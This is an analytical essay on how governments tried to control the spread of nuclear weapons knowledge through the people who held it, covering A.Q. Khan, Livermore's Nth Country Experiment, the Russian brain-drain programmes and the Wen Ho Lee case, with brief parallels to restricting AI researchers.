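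In October 1975 Khan behaved suspiciously at a nuclear trade fair in Basel. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* adds that officials caught him reading secret documents he had not been asked to translate. His employer moved him to other work, but nobody arrested him, and he left for Pakistan at the end of the year.

Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economy minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to detain Khan because it wanted to follow him. Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005) reports that Lubbers dated these requests to 1975 and 1986, while the Carnegie Endowment puts them in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Lubbers was speaking from memory decades later, so his account is plausible but not certain. If it is true, the authorities watched Khan instead of stopping him, and he escaped with the designs.

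Khan still needed parts, and his old contacts helped him get them. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007) describes how Henk Slebos, a Dutch friend from university, supplied Pakistan's programme for almost three decades. When Slebos's former boss warned the Dutch centrifuge company that Slebos was taking construction drawings to Pakistan, security staff suggested that the boss go along and grab the suitcase. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry concluded in 1980 that security at Urenco and FDO was lax, according to WISE, an anti-nuclear organisation.

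Pakistan used the centrifuge designs to make highly enriched uranium, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan's case was probably the most damaging known failure to control one person's access to nuclear knowledge, because it helped several countries overcome the difficulty of getting fissile material. But the designs were not enough without equipment and people who could use it. In 2003 officials seized a ship carrying five containers of enrichment equipment to Libya, and Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used what Khan was selling.

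### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists who had never worked on nuclear weapons to design one from public sources, to test how much protection the secrecy of weapon designs still offered. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and officials referred to the question of which country might be next as the "Nth country problem".

David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, started that spring. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Their task was to design a weapon that would give a small country "a significant effect on their foreign relations" if it built a few. They could use open literature and unclassified computing, but no classified information.

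Livermore isolated the physicists from its weapons designers. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because they might have learned from an expert's raised eyebrow that they were on the right track. They still needed Q clearances, because any design they produced would be Restricted Data.

The work took nearly three years instead of the one the lab expected, though it required only about three person-years of effort. By the end of 1966 Dobson and Selden had a final design for a plutonium weapon, and in April 1967 the laboratory held a "hypothetical test". The official report concluded that the design was credible without a real test, but that they could see no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. James Frank, the Livermore designer who edited the report, later told them that their weapon would have exploded with a force of the same order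 as the Hiroshima bomb. These details come from records that the National Security Archive (2025) collected.

*Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how many readers took the report as official proof that design secrets no longer mattered when the US government declassified part of it in 2003. There are good reasons to be more cautious about that conclusion. Frank said that not just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. They also worked at a laboratory with excellent computers and an extensive unclassified library, and they recorded some possible leaks of classified information, both at Livermore and in the open literature.

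Nobody built the weapon. The report estimated that making the plutonium would require several hundred workers and a plant costing about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, and called plutonium production the main expense. The experiment shows that secrecy could not stop capable people from producing a basic design by the 1960s, but it provides little evidence of how long they would have needed to build the weapon.

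### Why a design is not enough

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, argued in 1995 that building a nuclear weapon takes a great deal of tacit knowledge. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories and compared the histories of national programmes. They reasoned that if documents were enough, countries that started later should have found the work much easier, but the dates they collected suggest that these countries did not.

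| Country | Main effort began | First test | Years | Earlier designers took part | Tried to copy a known design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No evidence of it |

Britain had the best start because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. Fuchs helped most, because spying had given him an outstanding memory of the project and he had kept some papers. The British still struggled to handle plutonium and to make explosive parts of the right shape, and they had to solve again some problems that Los Alamos had already solved. Their final design differed somewhat from the one they had set out to copy.

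Pakistan had similar trouble. American officials said China had given it a tested design, but Pakistani engineers took several years to master it.

From the 1970s, Iraq tried to overcome these difficulties by collecting the open literature, obtaining useful computer programs and buying advanced machine tools from Western companies. It still had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort, and inspectors blamed a shortage of skilled people. But Iraq also lacked material for a bomb, because Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981.

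MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that almost every programme they studied had to make its own fissile material while it was designing a weapon, so the dates do not show which task caused the delay. The programmes also differed in funding and urgency. Some of the designers they interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress skills that only testing could maintain.

Livermore comes closest to isolating the effect of skill, because it had both American stocks of material and Los Alamos's documents. Its early tests fizzled, and its first success came in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened, though its unfamiliar designs caused part of the delay.

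Hydrogen bombs fit the argument about tacit knowledge less well. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first thermonuclear one, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five, China three and France eight. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that tacit knowledge may matter less at that stage. Later countries also knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, which early American designers did not know.

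MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If nobody designed or built one for about two generations, the experienced people would die without training successors, and a later programme would have to relearn the skills. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes this loss of skill among the steps that would make disarmament harder to reverse. "Uninvent" is too strong a word, as MacKenzie and Spinardi partly admit, because people would still know that the weapons work and could still read about them. But a long pause would probably add years to a new programme.

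The Nth Country Experiment is consistent with this, because the young physicists solved a design problem on paper, while the national programmes had most of their trouble with casting, machining and assembly. Frank himself told officials that understanding was much harder to transfer than a set of stolen blueprints.

### Why so few countries have nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine. Scarce material, tacit knowledge, treaties and alliances, and controls on people could each explain part of the gap.

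Many countries without nuclear weapons could build them. In a foreword to Slijper's report, the physicist Zia Mian cites an estimate by the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency that another 20 or 30 states could do so very quickly. Japan has skilled engineers and a large stock of separated plutonium, so neither a shortage of expertise or material nor American secrecy explains why it has no bomb.

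Political choices explain these cases much better. Most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Japan and Germany also rely on American protection, and South Korea and Taiwan gave up secret programmes under American pressure. Treaties and controls on material reinforce each other, because the treaty obliges states that made this promise to accept the agency's inspectors.

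For poorer or less industrial states that wanted a bomb, such as Iraq and Libya, a lack of material seems to have been the largest obstacle, followed by a lack of skill, and each made the other worse.

Controls on people probably mattered less, partly because governments often chose to share what they knew. Mian thinks every nuclear weapons programme after the Manhattan Project had some outside help. The United States trained more than 1,000 Indian nuclear scientists and engineers under Atoms for Peace, its programme to spread civilian nuclear technology. It also trained more than 100 Pakistanis, one of whom later ran Pakistan's weapons programme.

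Secrecy may have had its clearest success before the Army took over. Besides the graphite measurement, American physicists withheld a 1940 paper by Louis Turner of Princeton on making a new fissionable element in a reactor. Quist thinks publishing it might have led German scientists to try plutonium. A few dozen physicists held back these new results by agreement, which is much easier than guarding the knowledge of thousands of people for decades.

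This ranking could understate what controls on people achieved, because nobody can count the people who considered spying and decided against it, or those whom Soviet intelligence never approached because security agents were watching them. Nobody can count undetected spies either, and Seborer's case shows that a spy can stay hidden for a lifetime. A short list of known spies could therefore mean that the controls worked well or that investigators missed people.

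Historians know of no spy in the American weapons laboratories of the 1950s who did as much damage as Fuchs. Stricter clearances may have helped, but by then defectors had also exposed many Soviet networks, and fewer Western scientists admired the Soviet Union. Historians can't tell from the record how much each of these contributed.

### Whether the Soviet controls worked better

The Soviet Union kept its secrets better in the early years. Gordin writes that American intelligence had no agents in the country in the late 1940s. In 1949 the CIA began training former Soviet citizens to parachute in, but Soviet forces arrested almost all of them immediately and shot them.

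As a result, the United States badly underestimated Soviet progress. In September 1948 the CIA thought the first Soviet test would most probably come in mid-1953, but it came in August 1949. Houghton notes that American intelligence had judged the German bomb programme correctly during the war, which suggests that Soviet secrecy was part of the reason for the error. But the Soviets could not hide the explosion. American aircraft collected radioactive debris, and Truman announced the test within a month.

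Soviet weapons designers also seem to have kept quiet abroad. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union sent two to advise China, where colleagues remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". They shredded their papers when they left in 1960, but so poorly that the Chinese recovered useful data. The most damaging known loss of Soviet knowledge was probably the centrifuge design that Gernot Zippe took home in his head. Urenco's machines were partly based on it, so some of what Khan took came originally from a Soviet laboratory.

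The comparison is uneven. Many Russian files remain closed, so there may have been losses that outsiders do not know about. The closed cities were also in a police state that censored the press and let few foreigners in, and a Western spy would have struggled to reach an ordinary Soviet laboratory, let alone Arzamas-16. Until the end of the 1980s, the state could afford both to guard its weapons scientists and to pay them well, so it is hard to know whether security or pay did more to keep their knowledge from spreading.

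## What happened when the Soviet controls collapsed?

After the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Russia could no longer pay its weapons scientists well or watch them as closely as the Soviet state had. Yet researchers know of very few who left in the 1990s for countries that wanted bombs and missiles. If only money and policing had kept these scientists at home, many more should have left. The nuclear record contains no better test of this, but it is an imperfect one, because the closed cities kept their fences and Russia still had a security service.

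### How far pay fell

Western governments did not know how many people might leave. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) gives an estimate of 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists at the time of the collapse. The estimate includes those who worked on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on missiles, but leaves out thousands of junior scientists and technicians.

State funding for Russian science fell 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a 2004 lecture. Wages in the closed cities often came months late, and by the mid-1990s nuclear workers were repeatedly striking over back pay, as Sokova describes. In 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the physicist who directed the Snezhinsk design institute, killed himself. His staff had gone more than five months without pay, and PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study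 the region, attributes his death to despair at being unable to help them.

*Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (Tikhonov, 2001) reports a survey of specialists in five of the nuclear cities, including Sarov and Snezhinsk, and at three missile enterprises. More than 62 per cent of employees in the nuclear cities earned less than $50 a month.

### The flight to Pyongyang

In February 1992 a Russian called Anatoly Rubtsov began recruiting missile specialists in Miass, a city in the Urals, to work abroad. Most of the recruits came from the Makeyev Design Bureau, which was responsible for submarine-launched missiles and the shorter-range Scud. Rubtsov posed as a government official but was working for North Korea, and offered $1,500 to $4,000 a month. In August ten of the recruits travelled to North Korea to check that the offer was genuine, according to the *Chronology of North Korea's Missile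 Trade and Developments*, which CNS, a nonproliferation research centre, compiled from press reports.

On 15 October Russian police stopped 32 engineers at Moscow's Sheremetyevo-2 airport as they prepared to fly to North Korea. On 5 November the authorities stopped a second group, which brought the total to 64. They held the first group at a rest house near Moscow for two months and then let them go home. Russia's deputy foreign minister threatened to suspend diplomatic relations with North Korea, which promised not to employ Russian missile or nuclear specialists. IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles* puts the arrests in the summer of 1993, but Russian news agencies were reporting them in February 1993.

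South Korean media reported that Russia had also stopped nuclear physicists bound for North Korea in 1992. Those accounts differ on the date, the airport and whether there were 10 or 36 physicists, so they are much weaker evidence.

The controls eventually worked, but only after Rubtsov had been recruiting for eight months and ten people had made the trip. The Makeyev bureau's knowledge may still have reached North Korea. IOL reports that some of the bureau's designs resemble later North Korean missiles, though the evidence that North Korea obtained them is partly circumstantial. Drawings could also have reached North Korea without the people who made them.

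### Paying for civilian research

In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which would pay weapons scientists to do civilian research. A year later the United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine agreed to open a similar centre in Kyiv. The Moscow centre began funding projects in 1994.

Scientists proposed a project through their institute. At least half the scientists on a team were supposed to be senior weapons scientists, and their own government had to approve the project and certify that the senior members had weapons expertise. The centre then passed the proposal to the funders. For American funding, two or three US scientists in the field usually judged its merit, and officials from three departments checked it for military uses. They rejected a proposal for a rocket to launch several satellites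 at once because the same technology could launch several warheads.

The centres paid participants directly into their bank accounts. Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian worker earned about $4. In three days on a project, a senior scientist earned more than most employees in the nuclear cities earned in a month.

By March 2001 the two centres had received $328.5 million for projects, about $159 million of it from the US government. US-funded projects had employed about 9,700 senior scientists since 1994. In 2000 they employed about 6,500, or 9 to 22 per cent of the estimated total.

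Three-quarters of those 6,500 spent four and a half months or less on the projects that year. At $21 a day, four and a half months paid about $2,000, which Rubtsov's lowest offer would have paid in six weeks. The grants paid less than North Korea offered, but they made it easier to stay in Russia and keep doing science, which was probably enough for most people.

### The Nuclear Cities Initiative

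The US Department of Energy ran two programmes of its own. Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which began in 1994, paid weapons scientists for research that companies might turn into products. The Nuclear Cities Initiative, which the United States and Russia signed in September 1998, aimed to create lasting civilian jobs inside the closed cities while Russia shrank its weapons complex. It started with Sarov, Snezhinsk and Zheleznogorsk.

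Russian officials wanted 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs over several years. By December 2000 the initiative had spent $15.9 million and was employing about 370 people, mostly part-time, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001). About 70 per cent of the money was spent in the United States, mainly at the national laboratories. Around half of the 26 projects were not meant to create jobs for weapons scientists, and paid for things such as medical equipment and school exchanges.

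The largest employer, a computing centre in Sarov, provided about 40 per cent of the work. Its part-time staff did contract research for Los Alamos while still working on weapons at the Sarov design institute. The initiative was supposed to move these people out of weapons work, but it was giving them a second job.

In 1999 officials thought the initiative might receive $600 million over five years. Congress gave it $7.5 million for 2000 and $26.6 million for 2001, and the Bush administration requested only $6.6 million for 2002. Sokova reports that Congress provided more than that but combined the initiative's funding with the older programme's, and that the initiative's share came to about $21 million.

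### What specialists said they would do

Tikhonov's survey suggests that hardship alone did not decide who wanted to leave.

| Share of specialists who | Nuclear cities | Missile enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| had to take a second job | 58% | 28% |
| said conditions had worsened since 1992 | 89% | 67% |
| wanted to work abroad or emigrate | 14% | 25% |

The missile specialists had suffered less than people in the nuclear cities, but more of them said they wanted to leave. Among the missile specialists, 21 per cent said they would work in another country's military industry. They lived in or near open cities, so they may have had more contact with the outside world and less attachment to a protected community. People in the nuclear cities may also have been more careful about what they told a pollster.

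For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. About a fifth said they would consider working in a "rogue" state, such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. Half of the sample had received Western grants. According to the Wilson Center, 12 per cent of these scientists would consider such work, compared with 25 per cent of the others.

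Deborah Ball, who worked at the Livermore laboratory, concluded that the programmes worked. But the grants probably don't account for the whole gap, because scientists who win them are likely to have stronger records and more chances to work in the West, which would make North Korea less attractive anyway. If the grants did account for all of it, paying 9,700 scientists would have left about 1,300 fewer of them willing to consider moving there. A fairer test would compare grant winners with the 12 per cent of the sample whose applications had failed, but the 25 per cent figure also includes people who never applied.

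There are other reasons to be cautious about the survey. The two groups were equal in size, so their figures of 12 and 25 per cent average 18.5 per cent, but Ball gave 21 per cent for the whole sample, perhaps because some people skipped a question. The atomic ministry kept the researchers out of its institutes, so the sample included nobody from the main nuclear weapons laboratories. The State Department programme that the survey evaluated also paid for it.

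Older scientists were less willing to leave than younger ones, and those who had done weapons-related research were as willing as those who had not. The science centres favoured senior weapons scientists because those scientists knew the most, but they may have been among the least likely to leave.

### Why so few went

Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal, who introduced Tikhonov's report in 2001, knew of only one large group that had tried to leave, the one from Miass. They had seen no concrete evidence that anyone else had emigrated to work for a foreign weapons programme, though there was an unconfirmed report that three experts from a former Soviet country had joined the Taliban.

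At least one serious case became public later. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported strong indications that a foreign expert had helped Iran develop a system for detonating high explosives. A member state had told the agency that he had spent much of his career working on this technology in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. He was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, ostensibly to help make tiny industrial diamonds, and press reports linked him to Snezhinsk. Other cases may have gone unnoticed, but only a handful are publicly known, out of tens of thousands of people.

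Many specialists had better options. Pikayev said in 2001 that many scientists had left the closed cities for the West, according to Dawn's *Leftover nuclear nightmares* (2001). Others went into private business in Russia. Loyalty and conscience also seem to have mattered. Most of the scientists Ball and Gerber surveyed felt responsible for how others used their research and put Russia's interests above their own.

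Western grants can't explain why so few people left in the first years, because the Moscow centre funded nothing until 1994, after most of the fall in science funding. The police and Russian diplomats stopped the Miass group without help from grants. The grants may have done more to keep people from leaving later in the decade, when wages were still very low and people had spent their savings and lost patience.

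Specialists could also pass on what they knew without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a shift towards training foreign specialists at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government, citing national security, closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. Teaching in person can transfer tacit knowledge, and an exit ban does not prevent it.

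### What critics said and how the programmes ended

Critics in Congress thought the United States was subsidising the laboratories it feared. By late 2007, the Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention had completed or was running 929 projects, and the department said the programme had engaged more than 16,770 scientists. Auditors found that this total included people with no weapons experience, FEDweek reported. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian weapons institutes told the auditors that the programme helped to recruit and keep younger scientists. John Dingell, who chaired the House energy committee, asked whether it had "perversely funded a younger generation" of weapons scientists, according to the environmental group Bellona (2008).

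This criticism was largely fair. Extra income from abroad helps an institute keep its staff, whatever other work they do. But a designer who stayed at Sarov was not working for Iran, and Russia already had thousands of warheads. If the aim was to stop other countries from getting the bomb, strengthening a Russian laboratory somewhat was acceptable.

It was hard to measure whether the programmes achieved that aim. GAO told Congress in November 2001 that it was inherently difficult to assess how American aid affected scientists' motives. Sharon Weiner, in the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*, argues that managers responded by counting what was easy to count. They could report tens of thousands of scientists "engaged" in projects, but the number of new jobs was a few thousand at most. Counting engagement also drew in younger people who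 expected to stay in weapons work and posed little risk of leaving.

Weiner is fairer to the Nuclear Cities Initiative, noting that auditors investigated it twice before it could reasonably have produced results. Its managers eventually made it depend on a few large projects, and when those failed the government shut it down. Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention changed its name and expanded to Iraq and Libya. Russian security officials had long suspected that the American programmes were a cover for spying. In 2010 Russia announced that it would leave the Moscow science centre, which later moved to Kazakhstan.

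### Offering work instead of forbidding travel

A travel ban works on people who want to leave, provided that officials know who they are. An offer of other work can be made before people decide to leave, and it does not give them a grievance like the one Qian Xuesen had when he returned to China. But anyone can refuse the offer, and the work fills only part of a person's time. The science centres' agreements did not let auditors check what scientists did when they were not working on a project. Foreign funders also need the host government's consent, and four biological weapons institutes under Russia's defence ministry never submitted a proposal.

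Scientists did not necessarily see the two approaches as incompatible. Most respondents to Ball and Gerber's survey approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, even though half the sample had taken Western money.

Paying people to do something else was cheap in Russia. Employing all 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists full-time, at $21 a day for 250 days a year, would have cost about $160 million to $390 million a year in pay. Paying 10,000 AI researchers $300,000 each to stay out of restricted research would cost $3 billion a year. A rich government could afford that, and many of the researchers could find ordinary software jobs without its help, which a bomb designer in Snezhinsk could not easily do. Their spare time would be a harder problem than the money, because they might be able to continue useful work on a personal computer, whereas a weapons scientist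 could not make plutonium at home.

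## What did the controls cost scientists and their work?

Paying scientists to do other work mostly costs money. Watching and restricting them also harmed some of them directly, discouraged others from doing the work, and slowed the research of those who stayed. These effects are hard to measure, and the best figures come from outside the weapons laboratories.

### The case against Wen Ho Lee

Oppenheimer lost his clearance and Sakharov lost his freedom of movement, but Wen Ho Lee was jailed for months awaiting trial. Lee, a Taiwanese-born US citizen, was an engineer in the weapons design division at Los Alamos. In the 1990s American officials learned that China had secret information about the W-88, the most modern US warhead. The Energy Department thought the leak had probably come from Los Alamos, and the FBI investigated Lee from 1996. The department fired him on 8 March 1999, and the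 press named him the same day.

Investigators never showed that Lee had given China anything about the warhead, and by September 1999 the government was quietly looking for another source. But investigators had found that between 1993 and 1997 Lee collected secret weapons files, moved them to an unclassified computer system and copied them onto portable tapes. The files came to more than 800 megabytes, or over 400,000 pages, according to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001).

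Agents arrested Lee on 10 December 1999. He faced 59 counts of mishandling secrets, 39 of which carried a possible life sentence, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage. A senior Los Alamos official testified that in the wrong hands the files could "change the global strategic balance", and Judge James Parker refused bail. At first Lee was in solitary confinement for all but one hour a week, when he could see his family.

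Parker ordered Lee's release in August 2000 after seeing more evidence, and the government appealed. On 1 September it was still arguing that Lee was too dangerous to release. On 13 September Lee pleaded guilty to a single count of unlawfully keeping defence information, prosecutors dropped the other 58, and he went home without supervision. He was sentenced to the 278 days he had already served, when the normal range for the offence was 37 to 41 months.

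The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000) records that Parker apologised to Lee in court and said that senior officials had "embarrassed our entire nation". In a less often quoted passage, he told Lee that he had committed a serious crime and that 278 days of confinement for it was "not unjust". He objected to how the government had held Lee when no court had convicted him. Attorney General Janet Reno said the next day that she felt "very comfortable" with the government's decisions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney General Janet Reno's Weekly News Briefing* (2000).

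Senator Arlen Specter, who led the Senate inquiry, blamed both Lee and the government. He concluded that Lee had repeatedly lied to investigators and that nobody could be sure what had happened to the tapes. He also found that agents had failed to examine Lee's computer in 1994 despite having good reason to, and he questioned whether the harsh detention was meant to force a confession. He and a Justice Department review both rejected the claim that officials had targeted Lee for his ethnicity. However, Specter (2001), in *Reports On The Cases Of Dr. Wen Ho Lee*, told the Senate that his subcommittee had failed to reach bipartisan agreement on a report.

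Lee broke the rules, but his treatment was out of proportion to anything the government could prove, and it gained the government very little. Specter thought the final deal was only marginally better than one the government could have had in December 1999, before Lee spent nine months in jail. The suspicion about the warhead also hurt security, because the FBI concentrated on that leak while Lee's copying went unnoticed.

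### How bad security was at the laboratories

People who wanted tighter controls had good evidence of their own. In March 1999 President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to review the weapons laboratories. A panel led by Warren Rudman, a former senator, interviewed more than 100 witnesses in 90 days. The panel concluded in *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999) that the Energy Department had "the worst security record on secrecy" its members had ever encountered.

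Investigators had been warning about the same weaknesses for more than two decades. Around the time the department began in 1977, secret documents on the most advanced weapons were on publicly accessible library shelves at Los Alamos. In 1998 officials tried to delay and dispute a presidential order to improve security. The panel thought managers' attitudes ranged from grudging acceptance to "smug disregard".

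Rudman's panel was much more careful about what foreign states had obtained. In most cases it saw grounds for "plausible inferences" about espionage but no irrefutable proof, and it thought the damage might be unknowable. It criticised politicians for exaggerating. It also wanted the laboratories to keep recruiting immigrants and receiving foreign scientists, some of whom it considered almost irreplaceable.

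The panel denied that good science required poor security. It pointed to NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which had both done good science with respectable security records, and called this "a controlled experiment of a sort". The comparison is weaker than that, because these agencies had different secrets to protect and foreign spies may have tried less hard to get them. The panel's criticism of muddled management was more convincing. A department can make clear who is responsible for security without treating more of its scientists as suspects.

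### Who stopped applying and who left

In 2000 two associations of Asian American academics urged Asian American scientists not to apply for jobs at the weapons laboratories. *UC professor again urges Asian Americans to abstain from working at Lawrence* (Scharfenberg, 2002) reported that Ling-chi Wang, the Berkeley professor who led the boycott, was still calling for it two years later. In CBS News' *Wen Ho Lee Backlash At Weapons Labs*, Richard Mah, a senior manager at Los Alamos, said the boycott had greatly affected the laboratory's ability to hire Asian Americans.

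According to the historian Iris Chang, not one Chinese graduate student applied for the top postdoctoral fellowships at Los Alamos in February 2000. Before the Lee case, about half of the ten finalists would have been ethnic Chinese. Chang attributes this to the boycott, but Democracy Now!'s *Downloading While Asian* dates the associations' calls for it later, to March and May 2000. Los Alamos had also stopped hiring foreign nationals in November 1999, according to Route Fifty's *Energy labs tighten up* (2000), and only three of the 56 people who applied for fellowships that December were foreign. Lee's arrest and the hiring freeze probably both kept people away, and there is no good way to separate their effects.

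It's also hard to say how many staff left because of security. HPCwire (2000) reported that the departure rate among computing scientists at Los Alamos had more than doubled in two years. In one computing group, 14 of 34 full-time staff had left in the past year or were about to leave. But the laboratory's director, John Browne, said in Route Fifty's *Lab focuses on retaining staff* (2000) that overall attrition had barely changed in five years. He thought private-sector jobs and cuts to research and travel budgets mattered as much as security.

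Browne had an interest in minimizing the problem, but he was probably right about the private sector. Computing scientists were the people technology companies most wanted in 2000, so they could easily leave when the work became unpleasant. AI researchers today have at least as many other job offers. A government that put them under similar controls should expect them to leave at a rate closer to that of the computing groups than to the laboratory's average.

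In May 2000 two hard drives holding nuclear secrets went missing at Los Alamos, and in June they turned up behind a photocopier. The politicians Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, who reviewed the episode for the government, concluded in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000) that the investigation into the drives, the Lee case and a recent wildfire had together devastated morale and productivity. Some employees had taken second mortgages to pay lawyers. The staff they quote are anonymous and were speaking at the worst moment of the crisis, so their remarks are better evidence of morale than of lost work.

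Baker and Hamilton also warned that fear was making the secrets less safe. Employees will not report mistakes that they think could send them to prison, and one employee said he no longer intended to talk to anybody in security. Baker and Hamilton recommended that the department drop its "zero tolerance" policy so that people could report lapses.

### What the China Initiative did to researchers

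The best measurements of how suspicion affects scientists come from universities. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and technology theft. Many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed Chinese jobs or funding, with no charge of stealing secrets. Many of the cases collapsed, but several scientists pleaded guilty or were convicted. Sternstein (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties*, therefore overstates somewhat in writing that prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and then dropped nearly all the charges.

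The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US medical research, ran its own investigations into undisclosed foreign ties. As a result, 119 scientists lost their jobs, almost half of those investigated, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*. The Justice Department closed the China Initiative in February 2022. Matt Olsen, the official in charge, said grouping the cases under that name had helped create a "harmful perception" of bias.

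*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin who had tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. About 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, and those who had thought about leaving may not leave. The same paper used the addresses on scientific publications to show a steady rise in scientists returning to China. Chinese universities were also offering better jobs then, so the China Initiative can't account for the whole rise.

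*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia and colleagues, 2024) followed more than 113,000 US scientists from 2010 to 2021. It compared scientists who had worked with partners in China with those who had worked with partners in other countries. After the NIH investigations began in 2018, the first group's output fell relative to the second's, especially when influential papers were given more weight. The fall was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money, which makes it more likely that the investigations were a cause. Fear may not be the reason, though, because losing Chinese partners would also reduce output.

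*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn and colleagues, 2024) also covers the loss of new talent. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16 per cent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4 per cent less likely to stay in the United States afterwards. Hostility towards China also seems to have reduced the output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2 to 6 per cent. Visa rules changed and a trade war began over the same period, so these estimates reflect the whole political climate and not the Initiative alone.

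These results apply only partly to weapons scientists. People who apply for a Q clearance know that investigators will examine their lives, but most professors had not agreed to anything like that. The weapons laboratories also hire mainly citizens for secret work, so a fall in foreign students hurts them later and indirectly, by reducing the supply of future citizens and unclassified research. AI companies recruit directly from the group these studies describe, so the findings probably apply better to them.

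### How secrecy slowed research

Compartmentalization limited what a spy could steal, but it caused trouble from the start. The physicist Richard Feynman later said that staff separating uranium-235 at Oak Ridge did not know enough nuclear physics to solve their production problems or to see that they might have a serious accident. Work recovered only after he and others persuaded officials to let Los Alamos scientists share what they knew.

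Patents provide more evidence. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office put secrecy orders on about 11,200 applications, in areas such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped the office from examining the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended, which let the economist Daniel Gross study what happened afterwards.

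Gross (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that inventors moved away from the subjects the secrecy orders covered, that the orders held back commercial use, and that fewer later inventions built on the secret ones. He also found that the orders seem to have kept the technology out of public view, as the government intended.

The losses inside a weapons laboratory were probably smaller, because cleared colleagues could still read and build on one another's secret work. Outsiders may have lost more, because Restricted Data can stay secret for decades, while most of the wartime patent secrecy orders lasted a few years.

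Security also takes money from research. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, looked at what the University of Oklahoma spent on buildings and staff for restricted work. It estimated that security might add $1 million to $3 million a year to a research programme with a budget of about the same size, roughly doubling its cost. Much of this is the fixed cost of secure buildings and guards, so a laboratory with thousands of staff would spend a much smaller share of its budget on security. A small AI company or university group would be closer to JASON's example.

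### What isolation did to Soviet science

No study can compare Soviet science with what it would have been if its scientists had travelled and published freely. The effect of isolation is also hard to separate from the effects of other state policies, which imposed ideology on some fields, most disastrously genetics, and funded others heavily. The best evidence on isolation itself comes from *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018), which studies an earlier period, when the First World War and the boycott of German and Austrian scientists that followed cut many researchers off from foreign work.

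"Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production" compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research at home. After the First World War disrupted scientific exchange in 1914, the first group published fewer papers in top journals and produced less work that earned Nobel nominations. Output fell twice as much among scientists who had depended on the top 1 per cent of research as among those who had depended on the top 3 per cent. Isolation therefore seems to do most harm to scientists working at the frontier, whom a weapons programme most needs. But the effect would be smaller for weapons scientists, because they get much of their knowledge from inside their own programme.

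Soviet mathematics stayed strong despite decades of limited contact with the West. Borjas and Doran (2012) found in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* that when Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1991, American mathematicians who worked on the same subjects published less. The newcomers could hardly have competed so well if isolation had ruined their field. Mathematics may withstand isolation better than other sciences, though, because it needs little equipment, and the Soviet Union had enough good mathematicians to train and criticise each other.

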